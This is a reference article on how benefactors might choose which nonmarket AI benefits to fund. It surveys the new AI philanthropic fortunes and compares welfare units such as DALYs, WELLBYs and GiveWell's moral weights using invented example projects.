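# Choosing which AI benefits to prioritise: criteria, value disagreements and outstanding questions

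## What choosing AI benefits involves and who has to choose

An AI benefit is a gain in welfare that someone deliberately produces with AI, or with wealth earned from AI, beyond what ordinary sales would bring. Examples include a free flood-warning service for farmers who could never pay for one, and a vaccination campaign that an AI company's founder funds by selling shares. A coding assistant that a software firm buys at the going price is not an AI benefit, however useful the firm finds it. A benefactor is the company, foundation, government or donor that decides which AI benefits to produce, and no benefactor can afford all of them.

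The term "AI Benefits" comes from Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote a series of posts about it in 2020 while working at OpenAI. O'Keefe's *Introducing "AI Benefits"* (2020) starts with a loose definition, AI applications that are good for humanity, and then narrows it to the good that businesses would not produce for profit. He expects markets to create and spread many benefits, so he thinks a benefactor who wants to make a difference should look elsewhere. After a reader commented that markets might produce the vast majority of the good that AI does, O'Keefe changed his wording to make clear that he meant only the nonmarket part. A profit-making firm can also be a benefactor, because he looks at motive rather than legal form.

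Markets leave this part undone for two main reasons. The first is that some of it consists of public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. Sellers cannot easily charge for such goods, so markets supply too little of them. O'Keefe's example is the use of AI against climate change. If a seller can exclude people, as with a subscription database, economists call the product a club good. A product can also be only partly a public good. Once scientists publish the formula for a vaccine, anyone can use it without using it up, but each dose can go to only one person.

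The other reason is poverty. Firms respond to what customers will pay, so they may favour a small convenience that a rich customer would buy for $500 over something that would make a poor family's year much better but for which the family can pay only $5. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, discusses this lack of buying power alongside a lack of political power in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), a public conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. The people who would gain from a malaria vaccine have too little money to influence drug companies and no vote on American research spending.

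O'Keefe also separates benefits from alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on the right goals. In most of its meanings, alignment concerns the wishes or interests of the particular person or group the system serves. A system could therefore carry out its owner's wishes perfectly and leave everyone else worse off. A poorly aligned system could still do some good, though alignment probably helps. O'Keefe asks how an organisation should choose among the many "AI for Good" projects, whatever AI can do at the time, rather than proposing another one. These projects typically apply one technique to one field, such as language processing to schooling.

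### The questions O'Keefe left open

O'Keefe's *AI Benefits Post 4* (2020) divides the problem into selection, which means identifying possible benefits and choosing between them, and governance, which means the institutions that influence the choice and make it legitimate. He admits that the line is blurry, because people design governance to affect selection. For example, a foundation makes a governance decision when it asks a citizens' panel to rank its programmes, and the panel's ranking then settles a question of selection.

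O'Keefe thinks large benefactors should begin with a portfolio, that is, with several kinds of benefit at once. Anyone who dislikes risk will want to spread the money, but he gives two reasons that hold even for a benefactor who doesn't mind risk. Nobody knows yet which benefits work best, so someone has to try many. And people's circumstances differ so much from place to place that any single benefit would pass many of them by. Within the portfolio he leaves four questions open:

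- Should a benefactor provide direct benefits, which come from using AI itself, or indirect ones, which come from spending AI wealth on other things such as cash transfers?
- How much should go to options whose value researchers already know fairly well, and how much to speculative applications that may fail (the choice between exploiting and exploring)?
- Should the benefits be things that people in nearly any country can use, or should the benefactor divide the money among countries by population and fit it to each?
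- Should the benefactor hand out resources now, or invest them in the hope of doing more good later?

The choice between global and national benefits is the only one on which O'Keefe leans clearly to one side. Global goods are cheap per person, since a vaccine formula, for example, needs almost no upkeep once it exists. But their benefits are uneven, because people who would never have caught the disease gain little, and a government can block a website. National programmes fit local needs better, but reaching everyone in a country takes a lot of work, and a small fund divided among all the world's countries leaves each with very little. O'Keefe therefore favours global goods for small funds and finds national shares more appealing as funds grow, though he does not say how large a fund must be to justify them.

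### The new AI fortunes

In 2020, choosing which AI benefits to prioritise was mostly hypothetical. On 31 December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in the company's equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, whose report is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In 2025 the foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That ratio looks worse than it is because the foundation began the year with about $14 million on hand, and OpenAI announced the restructuring behind its new wealth only in October.

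Spending has since picked up. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, the chair of the foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that its spending should reach $1 billion or more within twelve months, divided among life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which covers children's safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Part of this money counts towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

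Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its own fund on 18 October 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund could make large donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, and singles out AI's effects on workers as a concern. A month later the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported in KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). At that price 5% is worth about $75 billion.

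Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Many employees have also pledged shares, encouraged by a scheme that matched early hires' donations three to one (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, the fund and these personal commitments together cover roughly 20% of its shares. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the November valuation, but nearly all of that is still in stock and much of it has only been pledged.

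How much of this will turn into yearly spending is anyone's guess, and the guess that most people in philanthropy now argue about is Nan Ransohoff's. In May 2026 Ransohoff, in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), added up three pools of money:

| Pool | Company value assumed | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $850 billion | 26% stake | about $220 billion |
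| Anthropic's co-founders | $900 billion | 13% stake, 80% of it pledged | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $900 billion | scaled up from $20–40 billion at a $350 billion valuation | about $60 billion |

The total is about $370 billion. If the donors want to spend 10% of it a year, they would give $37 billion annually. If both companies double in value and the donors aim for 15%, they would give around $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so Ransohoff's range would add between 6% and 17% to that.

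The company valuations behind these estimates change quickly. At Anthropic's November valuation, the co-founders' pledge would be worth about $156 billion by the same method, instead of $90 billion. In October, Olson valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion, whereas Ransohoff assumed $850 billion. Berger finds her figures reasonable as orders of magnitude, but he stresses that they depend on the share prices of two volatile companies and that the plausible range is much wider than one would infer from a single number.

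Reich doubts the 10% figure. He says that even the wealthy have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, and at those rates $370 billion would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion. This comparison is harsh, because donors have already pledged much of Ransohoff's pool or placed it in charitable accounts. Many of the employees' gifts sit in donor-advised funds, where a donor takes the tax deduction at once and decides later which charity gets the money. Berger puts the average payout from such funds at around 20% a year. Reich replies that some individual funds sit untouched for decades despite that average, and that no law sets a minimum payout. He also concedes that Ransohoff may have guessed far too low, since donors who expect AI to soon bring abundance have a reason to spend early.

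*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from the philanthropy adviser Geneva Global, raises a blunter doubt. It recalls similar excitement over the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and expects the new money to be less transformative than people think. That is a fair warning about enthusiasm, but it doesn't change Ransohoff's arithmetic. Even Reich's low rates would produce about half of what the Gates Foundation spends in a year.

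These sums also put numbers on O'Keefe's question about global and national benefits. Divided equally among everyone alive, the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is about 12 cents each, far too little to be worth delivering to individuals. Ransohoff's $37 billion is about $4.50 each per year, which is very little in a rich country but close to half a percent of income for someone who lives on $1,000 a year.

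### Governments, research funders and researchers

Reich also objects that Ransohoff leaves out government. Her account covers donors, intermediaries that pool their money, and founders who spend it. Public treasuries in the United States hold vastly more than all of them, and no philanthropist can keep supplying a successful programme to everyone for ever. Eventually a market or, more likely, a government has to take it over. Governments also provide benefits directly when they pay for a public weather service that runs on AI or open their health records to researchers.

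Researchers choose both by advising the people with money and by deciding what to work on themselves. In July and August 2026, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, published *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series of posts on how to spend $50 billion to $100 billion a year well. One post argues for new vaccines against diseases of the poorest people, and another for the care of mothers and newborns. A third argues against picking individual interventions and for putting the money into partnerships with countries' health systems. In choosing their own work, researchers also decide which benefits to pursue. A biologist might, for example, devote years to using an AI model to study a neglected tropical disease instead of a more profitable illness.

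Research funders stand between the two, and at least one has published a list of what it would like AI to achieve. Manyika (2023), in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, set out ten problems for AI2050, an initiative of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences that he co-chairs with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In shortened form they are:

| Group | Hard problems |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific limits of current AI. 2. Fix its failures of safety, security and reliability. 3. Keep ever more powerful AI under control and aligned with people. |
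| Impact | 4. Use AI on humanity's greatest challenges. 5. Solve the economic problems AI brings and seize its economic opportunities. 6. Widen access to AI and participation in building it. |
| Responsibility | 7. Develop and deploy AI responsibly across different cultures and uses. 8. Manage misuse, and competition between companies and countries. |
| Co-evolution | 9. Adapt public institutions and infrastructure. 10. Work out what it means to be human when AI can do so much. |

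Manyika does not claim that the list is complete, and he does not rank or price the problems on it. Problem 4 alone covers health, climate, mathematics and space exploration, so a funder who picks it still has most of the choosing to do.

### A formula for comparing projects

To rank projects as different as these, a benefactor needs some common way of keeping the books. The formula below is a simplification made for this reference:

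**value per dollar = (1 ÷ cost) × additionality × chance of success × Σ (moral weight × time weight × change in welfare)**

Σ means "add up" over every beneficiary and every year in which the project affects them. Additionality is the share of the benefit that would not have happened without the benefactor, so it is 0.5 if half would have happened anyway. Moral weight is how much a gain to one kind of beneficiary counts compared with the same gain to another. Time weight is how much a gain in a later year counts compared with the same gain today, and it is 1 for anyone who treats all years alike.

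Suppose a clinic programme costs $1 million and, if it works, gives 10,000 people a tenth of a healthy year each. With both weights at 1, the total is 1,000 healthy years. A 0.5 chance of success and additionality of 0.8 reduce that to 400, or $2,500 per healthy year. If the benefactor then counts these patients' gains double because they are very poor, the programme's value doubles, although nothing about the clinic has changed. Cost, additionality and chance of success are matters of fact, however hard to establish. The two weights are value judgements, and the change in welfare is partly one too, since someone has to decide what welfare consists of.

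Multiplying a result by its chance gives its expected value, the average a benefactor would get by taking the same gamble many times. A 1% chance of 100,000 healthy years has an expected value of 1,000 healthy years, so by this measure it is as good as a certainty of 1,000. Plenty of people would take the certainty, and they may understand the arithmetic but also care about the risk of achieving nothing.

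A benefactor should also use marginal values in the formula, meaning the good the next dollar would do rather than the average good per dollar so far. Suppose a health programme spends its first $10 million reaching a million people in towns, at $10 each, and its next $10 million reaching 400,000 people in remote villages, at $25 each. The average cost is about $14 a person, but a new donor extending the work to more such villages should expect to spend $25 or more. This matters a great deal at the scale of the new AI fortunes. Ransohoff notes that $50 billion a year would pay for a hundred organisations the size of GiveWell, which directs donations to charities it judges highly cost-effective. The hundredth would almost certainly find worse opportunities than the first. Falling marginal value is another reason to fund a portfolio, because a benefactor can do more good by moving money between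 uses until the next dollar would do equal good in each.

O'Keefe puts welfare first among a benefactor's aims, but he also wants benefits to spread fairly, decisions to be democratic where possible, and benefactors to be modest about predicting complicated systems. The formula can account for fairness through the moral weights, though clumsily. It leaves out democracy, modesty and whatever a benefactor learns from a failed project.

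### Four invented projects

We can test the judgements that go into the formula using four projects, each costing $10 million. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that the projects differ in who gains, when they gain and how likely the gain is.

| Project | Result if it works | Chance of success | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORECASTS | AI weather forecasts give 2 million people who live on $1,000 a year $10 more for one year | 0.8 | 0.5 |
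| DEMENTIA DATA | An open dataset brings forward a treatment worth 1,000,000 healthy life-years, 15 years from now | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| HENS | AI monitoring spares 5 million hens bad conditions for a year | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| OUTBREAKS | AI detection of new diseases cuts the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100 million | already counted | already counted |

The figure for OUTBREAKS is the overall reduction. It already accounts for the chance that the detection system fails and for what others would have done, so multiplying it by those factors would count them twice.

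Three of the four benefits are public goods, or close to it: a forecast anyone can read, a dataset open to every laboratory, and protection from a pandemic that would reach everybody. The fourth, better conditions for hens, depends on people choosing to pay for it, because hens can't buy better conditions or vote for them.

The projects cannot be ranked together in their current units. FORECASTS yields dollars of income, DEMENTIA DATA yields healthy years of human life, HENS yields years of a hen's life in better conditions, and OUTBREAKS yields a very small change in a probability.

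## Units for measuring benefit

Researchers have developed several units for comparing benefits as different as those of the four projects. The choice of unit can change how FORECASTS compares with DEMENTIA DATA by a factor of about 70.

### Money

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year, is a poor measure of the benefit of free services. A free weather forecast adds to GDP only if farmers sell more because of it, and any peace of mind it gives them is not counted. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* notes that GDP also leaves out unpaid care of children and the elderly, and that an accident can raise GDP through the repair bill.

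Consumer surplus comes closer to measuring what people gain. It is the most they would have paid for something minus what they did pay, so for a free service it is the full amount they would have paid. Economists can estimate it by offering people money to give the service up. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) ran experiments that paid participants only if they actually gave it up. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to stay off it for a month.

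Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put a similar question to users of AI chatbots, although this time the offers were hypothetical. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 Americans whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

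**chance of accepting p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)**

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α and β are the values that best fit the answers. The median valuation, the price at which half of users would accept, is exp(−α/β), or about $11 a month. The mean is the area, up to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each price, which is $124.50 a month. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate had reached $183 billion by July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

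A minority of users accounts for most of this total. About 12% turned down even $500, and the calculation treats $500 as their limit. If all of them would require $1,000, the mean would rise by $60, or nearly half. Respondents also had to imagine giving up AI while everyone else kept it, so some of the compensation they wanted may have been for falling behind their colleagues. That part of the value is not a gain for society as a whole when everyone has the tool.

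Most of this surplus comes from commercial products, so it is not an AI benefit in O'Keefe's sense. But a foundation could use the same method to value a free tutoring service. The results also suggest that users can gain much more than they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was only $14.2 billion in 2025.

The main problem with measuring benefits in money is that a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, as in the market, so richer people's wishes count for more. Income was only weakly linked to valuation among American users, so the distortion may be small within one rich country, but it is very large between an American office worker and a farmer living on $1,000 a year.

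### Healthy years

Health researchers count time instead. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost, and the total for a disease has two parts:

**DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with the condition × disability weight)**

A disability weight of 0 means full health, and 1 means a state as bad as death. Ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 therefore count as two lost years. Preventing one DALY gains one healthy year, the unit DEMENTIA DATA already uses.

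In the 1990s a panel of ten health experts set the weights (*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*), and other researchers criticised the reliance on so few people. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) instead surveyed about 30,000 members of the public, some in households in five countries and the rest over the web. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and picked the healthier one. The conditions are probably about equally bad if respondents split evenly, and far apart in severity if nearly everyone agrees, so a statistical model can turn the answers into distances. Some web respondents also compared life-saving programmes with programmes that prevent disease, which let the researchers place those distances on the scale from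 0 to 1.

Mild anaemia had a disability weight below 0.01, and acute schizophrenia had one of 0.76. People in very different countries mostly agreed. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

The weights were more sensitive to wording. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) rewrote 30 of the descriptions. Adding the social isolation that deafness can bring raised the weight for complete hearing loss from 0.033 to 0.215. A project that restored hearing to 1,000 people for ten years would gain 330 healthy years by the old weight and 2,150 by the new one. National averages can also differ widely despite the high correlations. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* surveyed 37,318 people and found that 55 of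 226 weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two.

DALYs are also designed to exclude anything outside health. Salomon and his colleagues asked who was healthier, rather than whose life was going better. A wheelchair user therefore gets the same weight in a city with ramps as in one without. A DALY count for dementia also leaves out the loss to a daughter who gives up her job to look after her father.

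### Life satisfaction

Another approach is to survey people, asking them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. A rise of one point for one person for one year is one WELLBY. If a therapy app raised 1,000 people's scores by half a point for two years, it would produce 1,000 WELLBYs. This unit can reflect loneliness, grief or a sense of purpose without anyone setting a weight for each.

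The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. The lower end of its range matches the value officials already used for a year of healthy life, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The central figure is £15,920 in 2024 prices, according to the Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics. The centre adds that the measure works for adults but that children have lacked an equivalent. The measure also can't be used directly for animals such as hens, because they can't report their life satisfaction.

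To value a saved life in WELLBYs, a benefactor also has to decide which satisfaction score is no better than being dead. Saving a child who then lives another 60 years at a satisfaction of 5 is worth 300 WELLBYs if this neutral score is 0, but only 60 if it is 4. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) used WELLBYs to compare doubling a person's consumption for a year with saving a young child's life, and the choice of neutral score matters a great deal to that comparison.

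Researchers also dispute whether the scores can meaningfully be added up. Doing so assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, and that one person's 7 is the same as another's. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the first assumption with experiments and found that people depart from equal steps only mildly. They then recalculated the results of more than 80 economics papers to see how much even mild departures matter. About 20% of the results could change sign, so that something which seemed to raise wellbeing would appear to lower it. Estimates of the relative size of two effects were much less reliable. For example, a benefactor choosing between a jobs programme and cash transfers needs to know how much income would make up for unemployment, and that amount could vary by a factor of ten.

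Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested the second assumption on about 3,350 online workers. They asked some questions for which everyone should give the same answer, such as how dark a circle is. Some people gave higher numbers throughout, and others used more of the scale. Correcting for these habits and for random errors cut the measured inequality in wellbeing by more than half. It barely changed the links between life satisfaction and traits such as age or income, but it did change several of the links between anxiety and such traits.

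For a benefactor, it matters less if people always answer too high than if they use only part of the scale. Someone who always answers a point too high will do so both before and after an intervention, so the measured change is still correct. But someone who keeps every answer between 4 and 8 on a 0–10 scale will report a gain of one point where a person who uses the full scale would report 2.5.

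Michael Plant still thinks researchers may treat the numbers as comparable, though he calls his case in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* a tentative defence. In a summary of an earlier version, *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, he draws on Schelling points, choices that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to make them. On this view, respondents who want to be understood have a reason to interpret the scale in the usual way. Plant admits the evidence is thin, and the calibration results partly count against his view. WELLBYs look good enough to tell whether a project helps, and perhaps to separate a very good project from a mediocre one, but not to choose between projects with similar benefits.

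### Capabilities and lists of goals

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also object to satisfaction scores, because people get used to deprivation. A woman whose family never let her go to school, for example, may report that she is content. Sen and Nussbaum would instead judge a life by the person's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Nussbaum has drawn up a list of capabilities that includes bodily health, affiliation with others and control over one's surroundings, but Sen has resisted fixing any single list.

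In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, a report from California Polytechnic State University, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) tried to turn this approach into a measure for AI. They start from a broad list of capabilities, choose those that matter in the field where the system will be used, and find a metric for each. The results go on a "Human Impact Scorecard", which can mix numbers with descriptions. In one of their cases, a hospital must choose between two systems for detecting diabetic eye disease. One might miss more patients who are going blind, while the other sends more healthy people for treatment. A scorecard would show both problems, but the hospital would still have to decide how many needless treatments are worth accepting to save one person's sight.

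Lists of targets also lack a common unit for comparing benefits. All UN member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, with targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, hunger and clean water. The goals' main attraction is their wide support, which *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) gave as a reason for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, to fund papers on how AI affects four of them. *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Aspen Digital, 2025) used the goals to look for neglected work. In a database of 13,592 AI projects, about 36% concerned industry and infrastructure and only 3.6% concerned hunger, the goal that people in a 28-country poll put first. These counts help show which goals are neglected, but they don't measure benefit, since one good crop forecast could do more good than a hundred factory apps. The goals also provide no exchange rate for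 a benefactor choosing between lifting 1,000 people out of poverty and connecting 10,000 to clean water.

Britain's Office for National Statistics keeps a longer dashboard of 59 measures. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that healthy life expectancy has declined over the long term while satisfaction with the health system has risen in the past year. Both facts are useful, but anyone with $10 million to spend still has to weigh them against each other.

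### Why $10 is worth more to a poorer person

A simple correction deals with much of what is wrong with money as a unit. Logarithmic utility is the assumption that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year then helps a person as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000 would. The formula, with welfare counted in doublings, is:

**change in welfare = log₂(new income ÷ old income)**

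A farmer whose income rises from $1,000 to $1,010 gains log₂(1.01), or about 0.0144 of a doubling. Someone earning $100,000 would need an extra $1,000 for the same gain, so a small sum does about 100 times as much good for the farmer. The factor of 100 measures only how much a dollar benefits each person and includes no extra moral weight for the worst off.

Logarithmic utility also favours spreading money thinly. With $20 million, a benefactor could double the incomes of 20,000 people on $1,000 a year, for a total of 20,000 doublings. Giving $10 each to 2 million people on the same income would be equivalent to about 28,700 doublings. Anyone who thinks $10 a year is too little to make a difference should distrust the larger figure, and FORECASTS consists entirely of gains this small.

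### Exchange rates between income and health

A doubling of income and a healthy year are still different things, so someone has to set a rate between them. GiveWell (2025) publishes the rates it uses to compare charities, which it last updated in July 2025:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one healthy year to disability | 2.3 |
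| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |

Consumption here means what a person spends or uses up, which for very poor people is close to income. To derive the 2.3, GiveWell divides the value it assigns to preventing a death at each age by the years a person of that age has left, then averages the results for ages ten and over. In a simplified example, 100 children are cured of clubfoot for 50 years. With a disability weight of 0.237, this is worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units, as much as doubling the consumption of 2,725 people for a year.

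In early 2019, GiveWell's weights for deaths came mainly from the personal values of its staff, who put a child's death at 48 and an adult's at 85. GiveWell then paid for a survey, described in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, in which the research organisation IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight asked how much they valued small reductions in their own risk of death, and whether they would rather a programme saved lives in their community or gave out cash. They valued preventing deaths more highly than the staff had, especially the deaths of young children. GiveWell combined these answers with its earlier work and raised both weights to 100. It later surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on deaths at different ages and used their answers to vary the weights by age.

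*Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that when IDinsight repeated the 2019 survey in 2025, roughly a quarter of respondents in Kenya refused to put cash ahead of saving one more child's life, however many people would receive the money. The 2019 answers followed the same pattern. Such answers have no meaningful average, because roughly a quarter of them are in effect infinite, but they still have a median.

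GiveWell calls its own approach unsatisfactory, and it acknowledged in a September post (GiveWell, 2025) that valuing a life at about 100 doublings has made income programmes less likely than health programmes to meet its funding standard. For comparison, GiveWell (2017) found that governments' figures often imply that a healthy year is worth two to three years of doubled income.

### FORECASTS and DEMENTIA DATA in one unit

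We can now compare two of the invented projects. In money, assuming that the benefactor prices a healthy year at $100,000:

- FORECASTS: 2,000,000 people × $10 × 0.8 chance of success × 0.5 additionality = $8 million
- DEMENTIA DATA: 1,000,000 healthy years × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10,000 healthy years, and 10,000 × $100,000 = $1 billion

DEMENTIA DATA comes out 125 times as good. For the comparison in welfare, let one healthy year equal two years of doubled consumption, a round number near GiveWell's 2.3. DEMENTIA DATA stays at 10,000 healthy years, if we ignore the 15-year wait. FORECASTS takes three steps:

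1. Each farmer gains log₂(1.01) = 0.01435 of a doubling, so 2 million farmers gain about 28,700.
2. Multiplying by 0.8 and 0.5 leaves about 11,480.
3. Dividing by 2 gives about 5,700 healthy-year equivalents.

DEMENTIA DATA's lead has shrunk from 125-fold to about 1.7-fold only because the dollar value of a healthy year is now measured in gains to the farmers. If a healthy year is worth two doublings of income, it is worth about $1,400 in small gains to people on $1,000 a year. The same exchange rate gives $100,000 only for someone on about $72,000 a year. The money calculation therefore valued health at a rich person's rate and compared it with dollars that went to very poor people.

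What remains of the lead depends on the exchange rate:

| One healthy year equals | FORECASTS | DEMENTIA DATA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 doublings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 doublings | 5,700 | 10,000 |
| 2.3 doublings (GiveWell) | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 doublings | 3,800 | 10,000 |

The first row is a realistic possibility, because GiveWell discusses doubling the value it puts on consumption, which would cut its 2.3 to 1.15 and leave the projects level. Converting everything to WELLBYs would not settle the comparison either. Draft notes for a March 2026 workshop run by The Unjournal, which organises reviews of research, put a healthy year at 5 to 10 WELLBYs, a twofold range that is wider than the gap between the projects.

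### Benefits that seem to fit no unit

Some people think this arithmetic cannot cover everything that matters. Knowledge may be worth having even if it never cures anyone, and a person may value running her own life, or its meaning, in a way that no number of healthy years would replace. IDinsight's respondents offer some support for this view, since nearly all of them refused to name any amount of cash when the choice was between cash for other people and access to family planning for a young woman. GiveWell accepts that its weights may leave out part of the value of contraception, such as greater autonomy.

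The usual reply is that a funder can't avoid the comparison. According to IDinsight, anyone who divides a limited budget among programmes is "already assigning values to these outcomes", without admitting it. For example, a foundation that spends $10 million on recording endangered languages has decided not to spend that money on clinics.

This is true, but the choice implies at most a minimum value for the recordings. If the clinics would have added 4,000 healthy years, the recordings were worth at least that much to the board. They might be worth 4,001 or 4 million, and the same board might make a choice next year that is inconsistent with both figures. The board may not have ranked the options at all. Its members might be unable to say which is better, and then learn that the clinics would add 4,040 years. If they had считed the options exactly equal, this small improvement should settle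 the matter in favour of the clinics. If they are still unsure, they did not consider the options equal, and no single number describes their view.

A benefactor can ask how large the uncounted benefit would have to be to change the decision. If a healthy year is valued at two doublings, FORECASTS trails by about 4,300 healthy years. It reaches the equivalent of 800,000 farmers, after allowing for the chance of failure and for what would have happened anyway, so the gap is about 0.005 of a healthy year, or two days, per farmer. A benefactor who thinks that a year of being able to plan ahead is worth more than two healthy days to a farmer, apart from the extra income, should prefer FORECASTS. This is much easier to judge than the value of autonomy in general. An uncounted benefit this small can decide a close contest, but it would hardly have mattered in the money calculation, where the gap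 was 125-fold.

### When a measure becomes a target

When money or prestige depends on a measure, people try to raise their scores, and the measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, if a fund pays for WELLBYs, a clinic can raise its scores by asking patients about their lives on a good day, and if the fund pays for healthy years, the clinic can turn away the patients who are hardest to treat.

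Consumer surplus has a particular weakness when the product is an AI system. A company can raise the amount people would demand to give up a chatbot by making it more useful or more addictive. Users might refuse $500 to give it up for either reason, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their estimate does not account for digital addiction.

The same thing can happen without any cheating. If ten projects would each gain 1,000 healthy years, but honest, imprecise estimates range from 500 to 2,000, a benefactor who picks the project with the highest estimate will expect 2,000 and get 1,000. This shortfall tends to grow as the benefactor compares more projects and as the estimates get rougher.

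Aspen Digital argues that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, influence which AI research projects get funding, and it wants new ones that reflect public goals, beginning with hunger. One expert whom Jenkins and Nericcio interviewed suggested that developers could train models directly to maximise numerical measures of moral concerns. Both ideas would direct effort towards neglected problems, but they would also give developers a strong incentive to raise scores, whether or not people benefit. Developers run benchmarks while they are still building a system, so a model could get an excellent score on a food-security benchmark without anyone eating better. A funder can guard against this by choosing projects on one measure and checking the results on another that nobody was paid to improve, such as how many meals families in the area ate.

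## Testing whether an AI application helps people

For most AI applications, nobody has established the chance of success or the change in welfare, two of the factors in the formula. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting through the Noise* counts more than 450 applications that aim to improve health or education in low- and middle-income countries. Few have been tested in a way that could show whether they do. Rethink Priorities' *AI for health*, a review of organisations in that field, seldom found the newest AI paired with solid measurement of outcomes.

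### From a test score to a better life

An AI application helps someone only if the model gives good answers, people use the product, they act differently because of it, and acting differently makes them better off. The Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder, built an evaluation scheme with one level for each of these four steps, and developed it further with the Center for Global Development and J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* explains that the aim is to keep testing and improving a product instead of waiting for a single final evaluation.

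The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, co-written by the head of the nonprofit Digital Green, applies the scheme to that organisation's advice app for farmers, FarmerChat:

| Level | Question | Results for FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Are the answers good? | On one crop benchmark, extra training raised the share of correct advice retrieved from 0.26 to above 0.5 |
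| Product | Do people use it? | Dropping a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
| User | Do they act differently? | About seven in ten users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on the advice |
| Impact | Are they better off? | Randomised trials are under way |

The success rates at each step multiply. If a model gives good advice 90% of the time, 40% of farmers read it and 30% of those readers act on it, then about 11% of farmers act on good advice. A model that always gave good advice would raise that only to 12%.

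Any step can fail. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra who got weather forecasts by text did not change what they did, perhaps because the forecasts came among up to a hundred messages a month about prices and crops. In Rwanda, community health workers already made the right decision about referring patients 97.9% of the time, according to research reported in Miller's *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs*, so even a flawless model could have improved those decisions very little.

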